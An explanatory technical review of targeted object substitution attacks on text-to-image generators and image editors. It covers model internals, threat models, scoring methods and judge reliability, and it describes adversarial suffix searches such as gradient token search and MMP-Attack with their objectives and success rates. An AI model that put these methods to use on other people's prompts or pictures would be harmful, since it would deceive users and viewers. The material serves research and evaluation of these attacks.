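# Targeted object substitution attacks on text-to-image generation and editing models

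## How image models turn a request into a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written request, called the prompt. An image editor takes an existing picture and an instruction, and returns a changed picture. An object substitution attack can target either. The attacker wants the picture to show one chosen object (the target object) in place of another (the source object), with the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, a user types "a dog on a beach" and gets a picture of a cat on a beach. The picture looks convincing, so only someone who knows the request would notice the substitution.

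Whether such an attack works depends on how the model turns the word "dog" into pixels. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published models. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2024) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; a denoising network, which uses those numbers to form a picture from random noise; and an image decoder, which produces the final pixels.

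### From words to numbers

The first version of Stable Diffusion uses an existing model, CLIP ViT-L/14, as its text encoder and leaves its weights unchanged, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. OpenAI built CLIP to match pictures with captions, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. A tokeniser puts the prompt into lower case and splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. "A dog on a beach" becomes five tokens, plus a marker at each end. Each token has a stored list of numbers, called its embedding, and the encoder mixes these lists layer by layer until the numbers for "beach" also reflect the words around it.

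CLIP's text encoder uses masked attention, as left-to-right language models do, so the numbers representing each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Words added to the end of a prompt therefore leave the numbers for an earlier word such as "dog" unchanged. They can affect the image only through their own tokens and the positions after them.

The encoder's output is a table with one row per token. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, uses the same encoder and gives the table's size as 77 rows of 768 numbers, with padding to fill the rows when a prompt is short. Stable Diffusion passes the whole table to the denoising network.

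These numbers carry visual meaning because of how CLIP was trained. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. One encoder turned each image into an embedding, and another did the same for each text. Each batch allows about a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 match an image with its original text. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of these matching pairs and lower it for all the others.

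Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products (the dot product) and divides by the lengths of the two lists: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|). The result runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the caption "a dog on a beach" sat at (4, 3), which has length 5. With invented positions for three pictures:

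| Picture | Embedding | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (3, 4) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Cat on a beach | (5, 12) | 20 + 36 = 56 | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| Bicycle in a garage | (−3, 4) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

The cat picture has the largest dot product only because its embedding is long. Dividing by length puts the dog picture back in front.

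A model trained to match pictures with captions can succeed without learning how the words in a caption relate to each other. If only one picture in a batch contains a horse and some grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find its caption, even if the model ignores which is eating which. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* by shuffling the words in the captions of two standard image-search datasets. Most models lost very little accuracy. They then gave CLIP pictures with two captions each, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. For a picture with a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption called the cat open and the door crouched. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Language researchers use the term "bag of words" for a representation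 that records which words occur but not how they fit together.

That description is only partly right, because CLIP's text and image embeddings each record which attribute belongs to which object, and the information is lost when the two are compared. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple linear classifiers to recover details such as the colour of the cube from CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene. On one set of synthetic scenes, the classifiers were right every time from the text embedding and 96% of the time from the image embedding, against 12% by chance. When CLIP had to choose between two captions for each of the same pictures, it was right 56% of the time.

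Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's output directly and makes no such comparison while generating an image, so the bag-of-words finding cannot by itself explain a generator's mistakes. CompVis give "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of a request that Stable Diffusion v1 handles badly.

### From noise to picture

The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. This was the main idea of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion. The first version of Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, so a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 grid, with 48 times fewer numbers.

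To train the network, the developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix in random noise ε. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as √ᾱₜ·z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε, where ᾱₜ falls towards zero as the step number t rises, until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption, and predicts ε. Its training error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. Because the caption helps with the prediction, the network learns what dogs and beaches look like.

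Generation runs the process backwards. The program fills the grid with pure noise, and at each of perhaps 50 steps the network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it. Most systems also make each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference, a method called classifier-free guidance. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into a full picture. The starting noise comes from a random seed, and different seeds can give very different pictures for the same prompt, so a single picture is weak evidence about what a prompt does.

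The words enter through cross-attention. For each region of the noisy picture the network computes a query, and for each token a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It scores every token by how well its key fits the region's query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds the queries, K holds the keys, and d is the length of each list. The region then receives MV, the average of the values V under these weights. In a region where the dog is taking shape, "dog" might score 2 and "beach" 0. If we ignore the other tokens, softmax gives these two weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the prompt contains one more token that scores 3 in that region, the new token gets a weight of 0.71 and the weight of "dog" drops to 0.26, even though "dog" is still in the prompt and its embedding is unchanged.

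Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, drew these weights as maps, one per word. Regions that show a bear gave most weight to the word "bear", and maps from the early steps already showed the picture's layout. They then generated a picture, stored its maps, and generated a second picture from the same seed with one word changed, reusing the stored maps but taking the values from the new prompt. A lemon cake turned into other cakes of the same shape in the same place. Without the stored maps, the same seed and edited prompt gave a picture whose structure was hardly related to the first. But when the maps were fixed through every step, a request to turn a bicycle into a car still produced a bicycle.

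Hertz and colleagues intended this as an editing tool, and they worked with Google's Imagen, which also uses cross-attention, rather than Stable Diffusion. Their result explains why a substitution can look so natural. The maps largely determine where things go and the values determine what appears there, so changing the values need not disturb the maps.

### What newer models changed

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: two CLIP models and T5, a language model trained only on text. Its denoising network is a transformer, the architecture used in large language models, instead of the older U-Net. The transformer joins the text tokens and image patches into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them, which researchers call joint attention. *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (2024) points out that the resulting map still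 contains the weights that link image regions to words, along with those that link words to words, regions to regions, and words to regions. In Stable Diffusion v1, the text embeddings stay fixed while the picture forms. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) explains that under joint attention, the text embeddings also change from block to block.

Newer models follow complex requests much better. Esser and colleagues report scores on GenEval, a test that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right properties. Stable Diffusion v1.5 already scored 0.97 for a single object, and the best version of Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.99. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.94 for two objects, and from 0.06 to 0.60 for giving each object its own colour. The models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning, so the text encoders alone don't explain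 the gains.

T5 contributes less than one might expect. Esser and colleagues switched it off and asked people to compare the results with the full model's. People preferred the reduced model in 46% of comparisons for following the prompt, close to an even split, and in 38% for rendering written text. For a prompt as short as "a dog on a beach", CLIP probably still provides most of the information the network needs. Adding T5 may therefore not remove weaknesses that come from CLIP.

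Other models have moved further from CLIP. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, takes input from both CLIP and T5, but its sequence of text tokens comes from T5 alone. Qwen-Image uses neither. According to *DiTailed* (2026), its text embeddings come from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures. FLUX.2 also uses a vision-language model, with 24 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs, 2025). An attack's success or failure on Stable Diffusion v1 is weak evidence of whether it would work on models like these.

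### How an editor takes in a picture

An editing model needs the input picture as a second source of guidance, and there are two common ways to supply it. The older one, from *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), stacks the latent of the input picture onto the noisy latent, so the network receives both the original and the unfinished content at every position. The other appends the input picture to the sequence as extra tokens. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) chose this method for *FLUX.1 Kontext* after stacking did worse in their first experiments. The network uses position labels to distinguish the two pictures and attention to connect them. If the user supplies no picture, the extra tokens are left out and the same network generates a picture from the text alone.

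Dulani (2026) notes in *Latent Fusion* that appending doubles the length of the sequence and roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Some recent editors, including *VIBE* (2026), still use stacking because it is faster, so a tester may encounter either design.

InstructPix2Pix also shows how picture and instruction share control. At each step the network makes three noise predictions: one with neither input, one with the picture only, and one with both. The program combines them as

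ε(none) + s_I · [ε(picture) − ε(none)] + s_T · [ε(picture, text) − ε(picture)]

A higher s_I keeps the result closer to the input picture, and a higher s_T makes it follow the instruction more closely. So if an edit fails to replace a dog, the only reason may be that s_T was too low.

Some recent models also pass the reference picture through the model that encodes the instruction. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a vision-language model processes the picture and the text in the same space. A change to the pixels could therefore alter how the model represents the request, as well as the picture it has to edit.

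### Where an outsider can change the object

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model produce something its user did not ask for. The alteration may be a few odd words at the end of a prompt, or changes to a picture that are too faint for people to see. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used such words to replace one object with another.

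A content filter blocks material in forbidden categories, such as violence or nudity. Some check the prompt before the model runs, and others check the finished picture.

A watermark is a hidden signal in an image that a detector can read. Companies use it to show where an image came from, such as which model generated it.

An attacker can change which object appears in the picture by intervening at three points in the process. The easiest to reach is the prompt. Anyone who can add words to it, or persuade a user to paste in a ready-made one, can shift the numbers that steer the image. Zhang and colleagues note that many models use a publicly available text encoder, so an attacker can study the encoder even when the rest of the system is closed. Security researchers call this a grey-box setting.

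The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and changing them can make an ordinary prompt produce the wrong object. Truong and colleagues say this is possible in practice because developers collect training data from open sources, where anyone can plant misleading examples, and because people download finished models from public platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an altered copy.

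An editing model also takes a picture as input. Users often edit pictures they did not make, and whoever made the picture controlled every pixel the model receives.

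## What counts as an object substitution and how to score one

Shahgir and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion draw a cabin when the prompt asked for "A backpack in a forest". Some pictures showed people in a forest, and others showed both a cabin and a backpack. Research groups disagree about whether such pictures count as successes, so two published success rates may not measure the same thing.

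An object substitution has to meet three conditions:

1. The source object is gone.
2. The target object is present.
3. The rest of the scene is still there.

The people in the forest fail the second condition, and the cabin beside the backpack fails the first. A cabin in a desert would fail the third.

For an image editor, a tester can check the third condition by comparing the output with the original picture. A generator has no original, so the tester would have to compare against a picture made from the unaltered prompt and the same seed. But Hertz and colleagues found that changing the prompt can rearrange the whole picture even with the same seed. For a generator, then, the third condition can only mean that everything else in the prompt still appears.

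The choice of objects also matters. Shahgir and colleagues wanted prompt pairs that differ by one noun, that the model can draw reliably, and that look different from each other. "A person in a park" and "a man in a park" don't meet the last requirement, because one picture can match both. They wrote 100 pairs by hand and generated another 1,000 automatically from photo captions, though some poor pairs got through, such as "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras". When they asked for the target directly, the model drew it correctly 82% of the time for the handwritten pairs and 70% for the automatic ones. An attack is unlikely to produce the target more often than a direct request does, so a low success rate may only mean that the model draws the target badly.

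### How substitution differs from other attacks

Most safety research on image generators concerns forbidden content, where the attacker can usually write the whole prompt and any picture in the forbidden category counts as a success. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, argue that this is easier than the problem they study. Their method, MMP-Attack, keeps a given prompt such as "a photo of bird" and adds four words that must override it.

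Other attacks only degrade the image. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) describes a search for prompts that lower image quality and weaken the match between the image and the request. On short prompts, the score for that match fell from 0.279 to 0.149. The score could drop this much whether a dog turned into a cat or a smear, so the drop is not evidence of substitution.

Erasure only has to meet the first condition. It is similar enough to substitution that one search method can do both. Shahgir and colleagues' method rewards similarity to the target prompt and penalises similarity to the original prompt. When they switched off the reward, the method only removed the original object.

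A style attack should keep the object but change the look of the picture, for example from a photograph to a watercolour. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a study of backdoors, treats changing the style, the object, the action and the whole prompt as separate goals. Turning a dog into a cat changes the object, while turning "pointing" into "holding" changes the action.

Substituting an object is harder than spoiling an image because fewer outcomes count as success. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a prompt for a dog produces a cat, which spoils the image but fails as a substitution if the attacker wanted a rooster. They also tested ATM, an earlier method designed to spoil images, on substitution. With words added to the end of the prompt, ATM produced the chosen object in 0.8% of images, compared with 0.1% for unaltered prompts and 17.9% for their own method.

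Keeping the rest of the picture also makes the task harder. Zhang and colleagues ran their style attack with and without a search term that protects the original object. Removing the term raised the share of images in the chosen style from 10.5% to 39.3%, but lowered the share that still showed the original object from 87.8% to 71.4%. They ran this comparison only for style. An attack on objects probably faces a similar trade-off, in which case a test that ignores the background will give higher scores to attacks that damage it.

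### Why innocent objects can still do harm

A picture can mislead without containing anything offensive. If a seller edits a photo of a house to replace the old boiler with a new one, the buyer is worse off, though nobody would object to a picture of either boiler. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about edits to images of people: a harmless instruction can become harmful when applied to a particular person. Its test set includes edits that place a suspicious object in an ordinary scene to damage the reputation of the person shown. Because the harm lies in what viewers come to believe, a filter that looks for forbidden categories may miss such edits.

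Attackers may also have commercial motives. Some image services save computation by storing partly finished pictures and reusing them for similar prompts. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can poison this store so that a logo appears in pictures made for later prompts. This is insertion rather than substitution, because nothing has to disappear, but it shows how someone could profit from putting a harmless-looking object in a stranger's picture.

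### Who acts and who is deceived

Besides the grey-box setting, where the attacker can study the text encoder, researchers often consider white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole model, and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the outputs. A black-box attacker can still search for words on an open model and try them on the closed one, as Yang and colleagues did.

| Who acts | What they change | Who is deceived | Access needed |
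|---|---|---|---|
| User of a generator | Their own prompt | The service, or anyone who trusts the prompt as a description of the picture | Usually the text encoder; outputs alone if words found on another model work |
| User of an editor | Someone else's picture, with an ordinary instruction | People who see the result | Any capable editor |
| Third party | A prompt that someone else will use | The user | A way to alter the prompt, and usually the text encoder |
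| Third party | A picture that someone else will edit | The person editing it | Control of the picture, and usually a copy of the editor or a similar model |
| Model supplier | Training data or weights | Everyone who uses the model | Control of the training or of the published files |

In the second row, the model does what its user asks, so making it more resistant to adversarial inputs would not help. Grebe and colleagues consider an attacker who runs an openly published editing model on their own computer, where no company can refuse the request or add a watermark.

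Anyone who claims that a model resists substitution should specify which rows the claim covers. For instance, keeping the text encoder secret makes the attacks in the first and third rows harder but doesn't protect against a supplier who has tampered with the weights.

### How researchers decide what counts

Shahgir and colleagues score each image by asking a vision-language model whether the image matches the original prompt and whether it matches the target prompt. An image that matches only the target scores +1, one that matches only the original scores −1, and any other image, such as the cabin with the backpack beside it, scores 0. They generate five images with each adversarial suffix, the string of words added to the prompt, and call the suffix successful if at least three match the target.

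The caption, "A cabin in a forest", includes the setting, so this test covers part of the third condition. An image of a cabin in a desert should fail. But the caption gives no reason to fail an image if the attack adds a lake or turns the photograph into a cartoon.

Yang and colleagues use an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. They report how often it fails to find the source, how often it finds the target, and how often it does both in the same image. The detector does not check the background, and their prompts, all of the form "a photo of bird", leave almost no background to check.

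Zhang and colleagues score an attack only by whether a classifier assigns the picture to the target category, and they don't separately test whether the source object is gone. Their classifier is a version of CLIP, and their attack searches for prompts whose CLIP features are close to those of pictures of the target. A judge from the same family may share the weaknesses that the attack exploits, so it is worth checking a sample with a different judge.

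Work on image editing comes closer to testing all three conditions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, include 166 instructions to replace one object with another, such as "Replace stone gray railing with wooden fence." A detector checks whether the old object has gone and the new one has arrived. A separate score covers the rest of the scene. To compute it, they cut out every region where an object appears in the original or the edited picture and compare the remaining background in the two. They also compare each object that should have stayed the same:

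consistency = ½ × (background similarity + average similarity of unchanged objects)

They measure similarity with DINOv3, a model that turns images into embeddings, because comparing pixels directly would penalise an object that had only moved slightly.

Scoring consistency separately shows a difference between models that a success rate alone would hide. On the first instruction in each series, GPT-Image-1 followed the instruction 73% of the time and scored 81 out of 100 for consistency, while FLUX.1-Kontext-dev followed it 60% of the time and scored 95. These figures cover nine kinds of edit, including replacement. Consistency has no natural pass mark, so a tester has to choose one and state it.

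Grebe and colleagues combine several requirements into one yes-or-no question. An edit succeeds only if the requested change is present and correct, nothing important has changed that wasn't requested, people and objects keep their identity unless the instruction says otherwise, and the image has no major defects. This test is strict, but you can't tell from a "no" which requirement the edit failed.

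| Scoring rule | Source gone | Target present | Rest kept | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahgir and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only what the caption mentions | Suffixes with at least three good images in five |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | No | Images, or prompts with a success among the first five or ten |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Separate score | Edits |
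| Grebe and colleagues | Within one overall judgement | Within one overall judgement | Within one overall judgement | Edits |

### What one result looks like in full

Yang and colleagues tested MMP-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five kinds of object: car, dog, person, bird and knife. Each could be the source or the target, which gives 20 ordered pairs. They found one suffix per pair and generated 100 images with each, or 2,000 in all. The source was absent from 92.0% of the images, the target was present in 87.2%, and 81.8% met both conditions.

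The outcomes for the remaining images follow from those three numbers. The source was absent from 92.0% of images and the target had replaced it in 81.8%, so 92.0 − 81.8 = 10.2% contained neither object. The target was present in 87.2%, so 87.2 − 81.8 = 5.4% contained both. The other 2.6% contained only the source.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Source absent** | 81.8% (substitution) | 10.2% (neither object) |
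| **Source present** | 5.4% (both objects) | 2.6% (attack had no visible effect) |

Checking only whether the source disappeared would have given a success rate of 92.0%, and checking only whether the target appeared would have given 87.2%. The most common failure was an image with neither object. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same calculation gives 86.4% substitutions, 8.8% with neither object, 4.6% with both and 0.2% with the source alone.

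Ordinary prompts sometimes fail too. When Yang and colleagues added no suffix, the detector failed to find the requested object in 1.6% of images from version 1.4 and 5.0% from version 2.1. Without that control, a tester could mistake errors by the model or detector for the effects of an attack.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

A success rate per image and a success rate per suffix are different quantities. Suppose that each image from a certain suffix has a 60% chance of showing the swap. Under Shahgir and colleagues' rule, the suffix succeeds if three, four or five of its five images do. The chance of that is

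10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So 60% per image becomes about 68% per suffix. The rule pushes rates above one half up and rates below one half down. Counting a prompt as a success if any of its images works has a much larger effect:

| Chance per image | At least three of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
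| 60% | 68% | 99% |

Shahgir and colleagues' best-known figure, a 60% success rate for the most vulnerable pairs, is a rate per suffix, so it is not directly comparable to Yang and colleagues' 81.8%, which is a rate per image.

The right unit depends on the threat. A user who can generate images until one works needs only one success, so the last column describes the risk. Someone who inserts words into another person's prompt may get only one image, so the rate per image matters.

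The table assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words inside the prompt instead of adding them at the end, 25.7% of images showed the target. If every prompt had a 25.7% chance per image, about 77% of prompts would have produced at least one success in five images, and 95% in ten. The actual figures were 40.0% and 44.8%, so the successes must have come mostly from a minority of prompts that worked often. The average across images doesn't show this, so testers should also publish the rate for each prompt or object pair.

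### What a failed attack proves

A test with no successes puts an upper limit on an attack's true success rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. If each image has probability p of success, n independent images will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 3% and 100 images, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, so zero successes in 100 images rules out a true rate of 3% or more at the 95% confidence level.

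When no image shows a success, the highest plausible success rate is roughly three divided by the number of images. A tester who wants to exclude rates above 1% therefore needs about 300 images without a success. The approximation is inaccurate for small tests, which exclude little anyway. Five failures out of five are still compatible with a true rate of 45%. Shahgir and colleagues ran their search ten times for each pair, and where all ten suffixes failed, the true rate per suffix could still be as high as 26%.

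Images from one suffix are also not independent evidence about the attack as a whole. Yang and colleagues' 2,000 images come from only 20 suffixes. They show precisely how those 20 behave, but a second run of the search might find better or worse ones. The sample size for judging how well the method works on a new pair of objects is therefore closer to 20 than to 2,000. If an attack fails in testing, others that the tester did not try might still work.

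### How far to trust an automatic judge

Checking thousands of images by hand is tedious, so nearly every published success rate relies on a model to classify them. Shahgir and colleagues checked their model-based classifications against 200 images labelled by three volunteers, taking the majority label as correct. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, matched that label on 79% of images when choosing between target, source and neither, and on 86% when deciding only whether the attack had succeeded. CLIP matched it on 62% and 70%, respectively.

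Those percentages are less impressive than they look. If about a quarter of the images were real successes, a judge that rejected every picture would be right 75% of the time and would beat CLIP. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Chen and colleagues' results for object replacement, a CLIP-based judge had a kappa of 0.01 even though its F1 score was 0.82. F1 is a common accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed successes. Their detector reached a kappa of 0.54, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.60.

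Newer judges are better, at least on simple questions. In *KnowVis* (2026), the judge's answers to individual yes-or-no questions about 480 generated images matched human answers about 98% of the time. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement on 365 questions, but on the 117 that required the judge to find specific evidence in the picture, asking the model directly gave only 68.4% agreement. A large cat in the middle of a beach should be easy to judge, but a small object in a crowded room may not be.

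The way a question is worded also affects how well a judge agrees with human labels. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) compared judges with human labels on 600 images, using prompts that forbid something, such as "a non-wooden bench". The strongest judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a kappa of 0.48 when it answered a single question about the whole prompt and 0.74 when it answered a separate question for each requirement. Kappa fell to 0.67 when the separate questions about forbidden features were phrased negatively, like "is the bench non-wooden?"

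Elfatairy and colleagues tested forbidden colours, materials and positions rather than missing objects, so their evidence on substitution is indirect. A tester can still easily apply the lesson by asking "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" as separate questions and counting a substitution when the first answer is no and the second is yes.

Detectors can also become outdated. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that a popular benchmark's detector-based judge agreed well with people when it was new, but less well as image models improved. In an audit for *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined images that the old judge had marked as failures and disagreed with some verdicts in every category of the benchmark, including colour, counting and position. The choice of detector can matter too. When Chen and colleagues replaced their detector with a weaker one, OWL-ViT, agreement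 with people on whether an edit had followed its instruction fell from 81% to 54%, because OWL-ViT often missed objects in plain view.

If the detector misses the source object, a failed substitution may look like a success, and if it misses the target object, a successful one looks like a failure. False detections can also cause scoring errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an editor correctly replaced a stone railing with a wooden fence, but the detector labelled the fence as both and marked the edit as a failure.

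Judging whether an edit preserved the rest of the scene is harder than judging the swap. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compares a vision-language judge with three people on 100 edits. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.66 for carrying out the instruction and 0.59 for preserving everything else. On average, the judge scored higher than the people on carrying out the instruction (3.43 against 2.84 out of 4) and lower on preservation (2.26 against 2.73 out of 3).

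*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) shows a wider gap between what judges do well and badly. Gemini-3-Flash's rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's on whether edits followed the reasoning in the instruction. On whether the result looked plausible, the judge that the researchers chose as closest to people reached only 0.41. Some scoring schemes hide such differences. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes a common score that combines how well an edit follows the instruction with how well it avoids unwanted changes. An attack that swaps the object but ruins the background could get the same score as one that neither swaps the object nor preserves the background well.

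A judge that ranks methods as people do can still give a misleading rate, and a judge checked on one editor may not suit another. Grebe and colleagues compared four ways of protecting pictures from editing, and their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranked them almost exactly as people did. But on one set of 150 edits that the model FIBO-Edit made to unprotected pictures, Gemini accepted 67% and people accepted 86%.

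Judge errors matter most when the true rate is low, as it would be for a model claimed to be resistant. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real substitutions and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate will be 56%. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 6%, and most of the apparent successes will be mistakes. Running the judge on images from unaltered prompts shows how often it reports a substitution when none was attempted. In Yang and colleagues' control, the detector found the target without the source in 0.0% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.1% from version 2.1.

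## Testing whether altered prompts can swap an object

The first prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion could make an object vanish, but the attacker could not control what replaced it. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) added five characters to the end of a prompt. They searched for characters that moved the prompt's CLIP embedding as far as possible from the original, without running the image model. Over 20 prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the original prompt, fell from 0.277 to 0.203. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271.

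Zhuang and colleagues also describe a "targeted" version, but it is meant to remove an object rather than swap it. To erase the man from "A snake and a young man", they took ten sentences ending in "and a young man" and computed each embedding with and without those words. They kept the entries that moved in the same direction all ten times, then searched for characters that changed those entries.

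Du, Li and colleagues followed with ATM, a white-box attack, in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*. At each step, ATM generates a picture, passes it to a CLIP classifier, and adjusts the words around the object's name, repeating until the classifier no longer recognises the object. It succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, but any wrong picture counted as a success.

Stray characters are a poor way to put a chosen object into a picture, so an attacker needs words to do it. When Shahgir and colleagues limited their own search to five such characters, they could remove the flower from "a bee sitting on a flower" but could not replace it with a leaf. They suspect that the characters disturb the embedding without adding information.

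### Searching for words that pull towards the target

Shahgir and colleagues give every candidate prompt x a score:

S(x) = w_t · cos(H(target), H(x)) − w_s · cos(H(source), H(x))

H is the text encoder's full output, with all 77 rows joined into one list. The source is the original prompt, such as "A backpack in a forest", and the target is the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow, such as "A cabin in a forest". (One sentence in the paper reverses the two labels, but the equation only makes sense this way round.) Both weights were 1 in the experiments, so a candidate with a similarity of 0.80 to the target and 0.70 to the source would score 0.10.

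The suffix cannot alter the rows for the opening marker and "A backpack in a forest", which make up about six of the 77. The search can change only the other 71, which hold the suffix and the padding after it.

With 49,408 tokens to choose from, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible suffixes of five tokens, far too many to try. The search therefore repeats four steps 100 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the score, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score in each position.
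2. Keep the five most promising tokens for each position.
3. Build 512 new suffixes by drawing from those tokens at random.
4. Run all 512 through the text encoder and keep the one with the highest actual score.

The single-token version changes one position in each new suffix. The multiple-token version starts by changing every position and gradually reduces the share to a quarter. Shahgir and colleagues expected this to work well with CLIP, because an encoder that is not very sensitive to how words fit together should tolerate several changes at once.

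Single-token suffixes succeeded 24.4% of the time and multiple-token suffixes 26.4% of the time against Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 100 handwritten pairs with ten searches per pair. With 1,000 suffixes of each kind, the gap of two percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. On the 1,000 pairs from photo captions, the multiple-token search succeeded 18.9% of the time. Some of that drop probably comes from the pairs, since the model also drew those targets less reliably when prompted for them directly.

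### Matching a picture as well as a caption

Yang and colleagues argue that a target caption alone is a poor guide. They filled 100 sentence templates with four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person) and compared the embeddings of the sentences with those of the images generated from them. The sentences grouped by template, while the images grouped by subject. In a smaller sample, sentences with the same template but different subjects were less than 2 units apart, and sentences with different templates were more than 7 apart. A search that only minimizes the distance to a caption can therefore find a prompt that resembles the sentence but doesn't produce the target object.

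Their method, MMP-Attack, compares the altered prompt with a caption such as "a photo of bird" and with an actual picture of a bird. It maximises

cos(v, v_image) + λ · cos(v, v_text)

where v is the single embedding that CLIP gives to the whole prompt. The best setting was λ = 0.1, which gives the picture ten times the weight of the caption. Success fell quickly when they raised λ further.

Gradients guide small, continuous adjustments, but words are discrete. MMP-Attack therefore keeps an adjustable list of numbers for each of the four suffix positions. In each round, it finds the word whose embedding is nearest to each list, gives those words to the text encoder, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the lists. After enough adjustments, a list ends up nearer to a different word, which then replaces the old one in the suffix. The search runs for 10,000 rounds and takes about six minutes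 on one consumer graphics card.

Yang and colleagues allowed only whole English words and removed the target's name and its closest synonyms. The search did best when it started from the nearest word still allowed. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it succeeded 81.8% of the time when it started there, compared with 74.4% when it started from random words.

They compared MMP-Attack with other methods on the 20 object pairs described earlier, again counting only images with the target and without the source:

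| Words added to the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Four random words | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Zhuang and colleagues' search, adapted | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 81.8% | 86.4% |

Yang and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion, a method for producing forbidden images, to aim for a target caption by using gradients to guide token replacement, much like Shahgir and colleagues' search. Its lower scores fit the argument that a caption alone is a poor guide, but the methods being compared also optimise differently, so the use of a picture may not explain the whole difference in scores.

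A suffix made for one source object often works on others. Yang and colleagues added each Stable Diffusion 1.4 suffix to prompts for the other three objects, and success rates ranged from 34% to 99%. An attacker who wants the model to generate birds may therefore not need to know which object the user will ask for.

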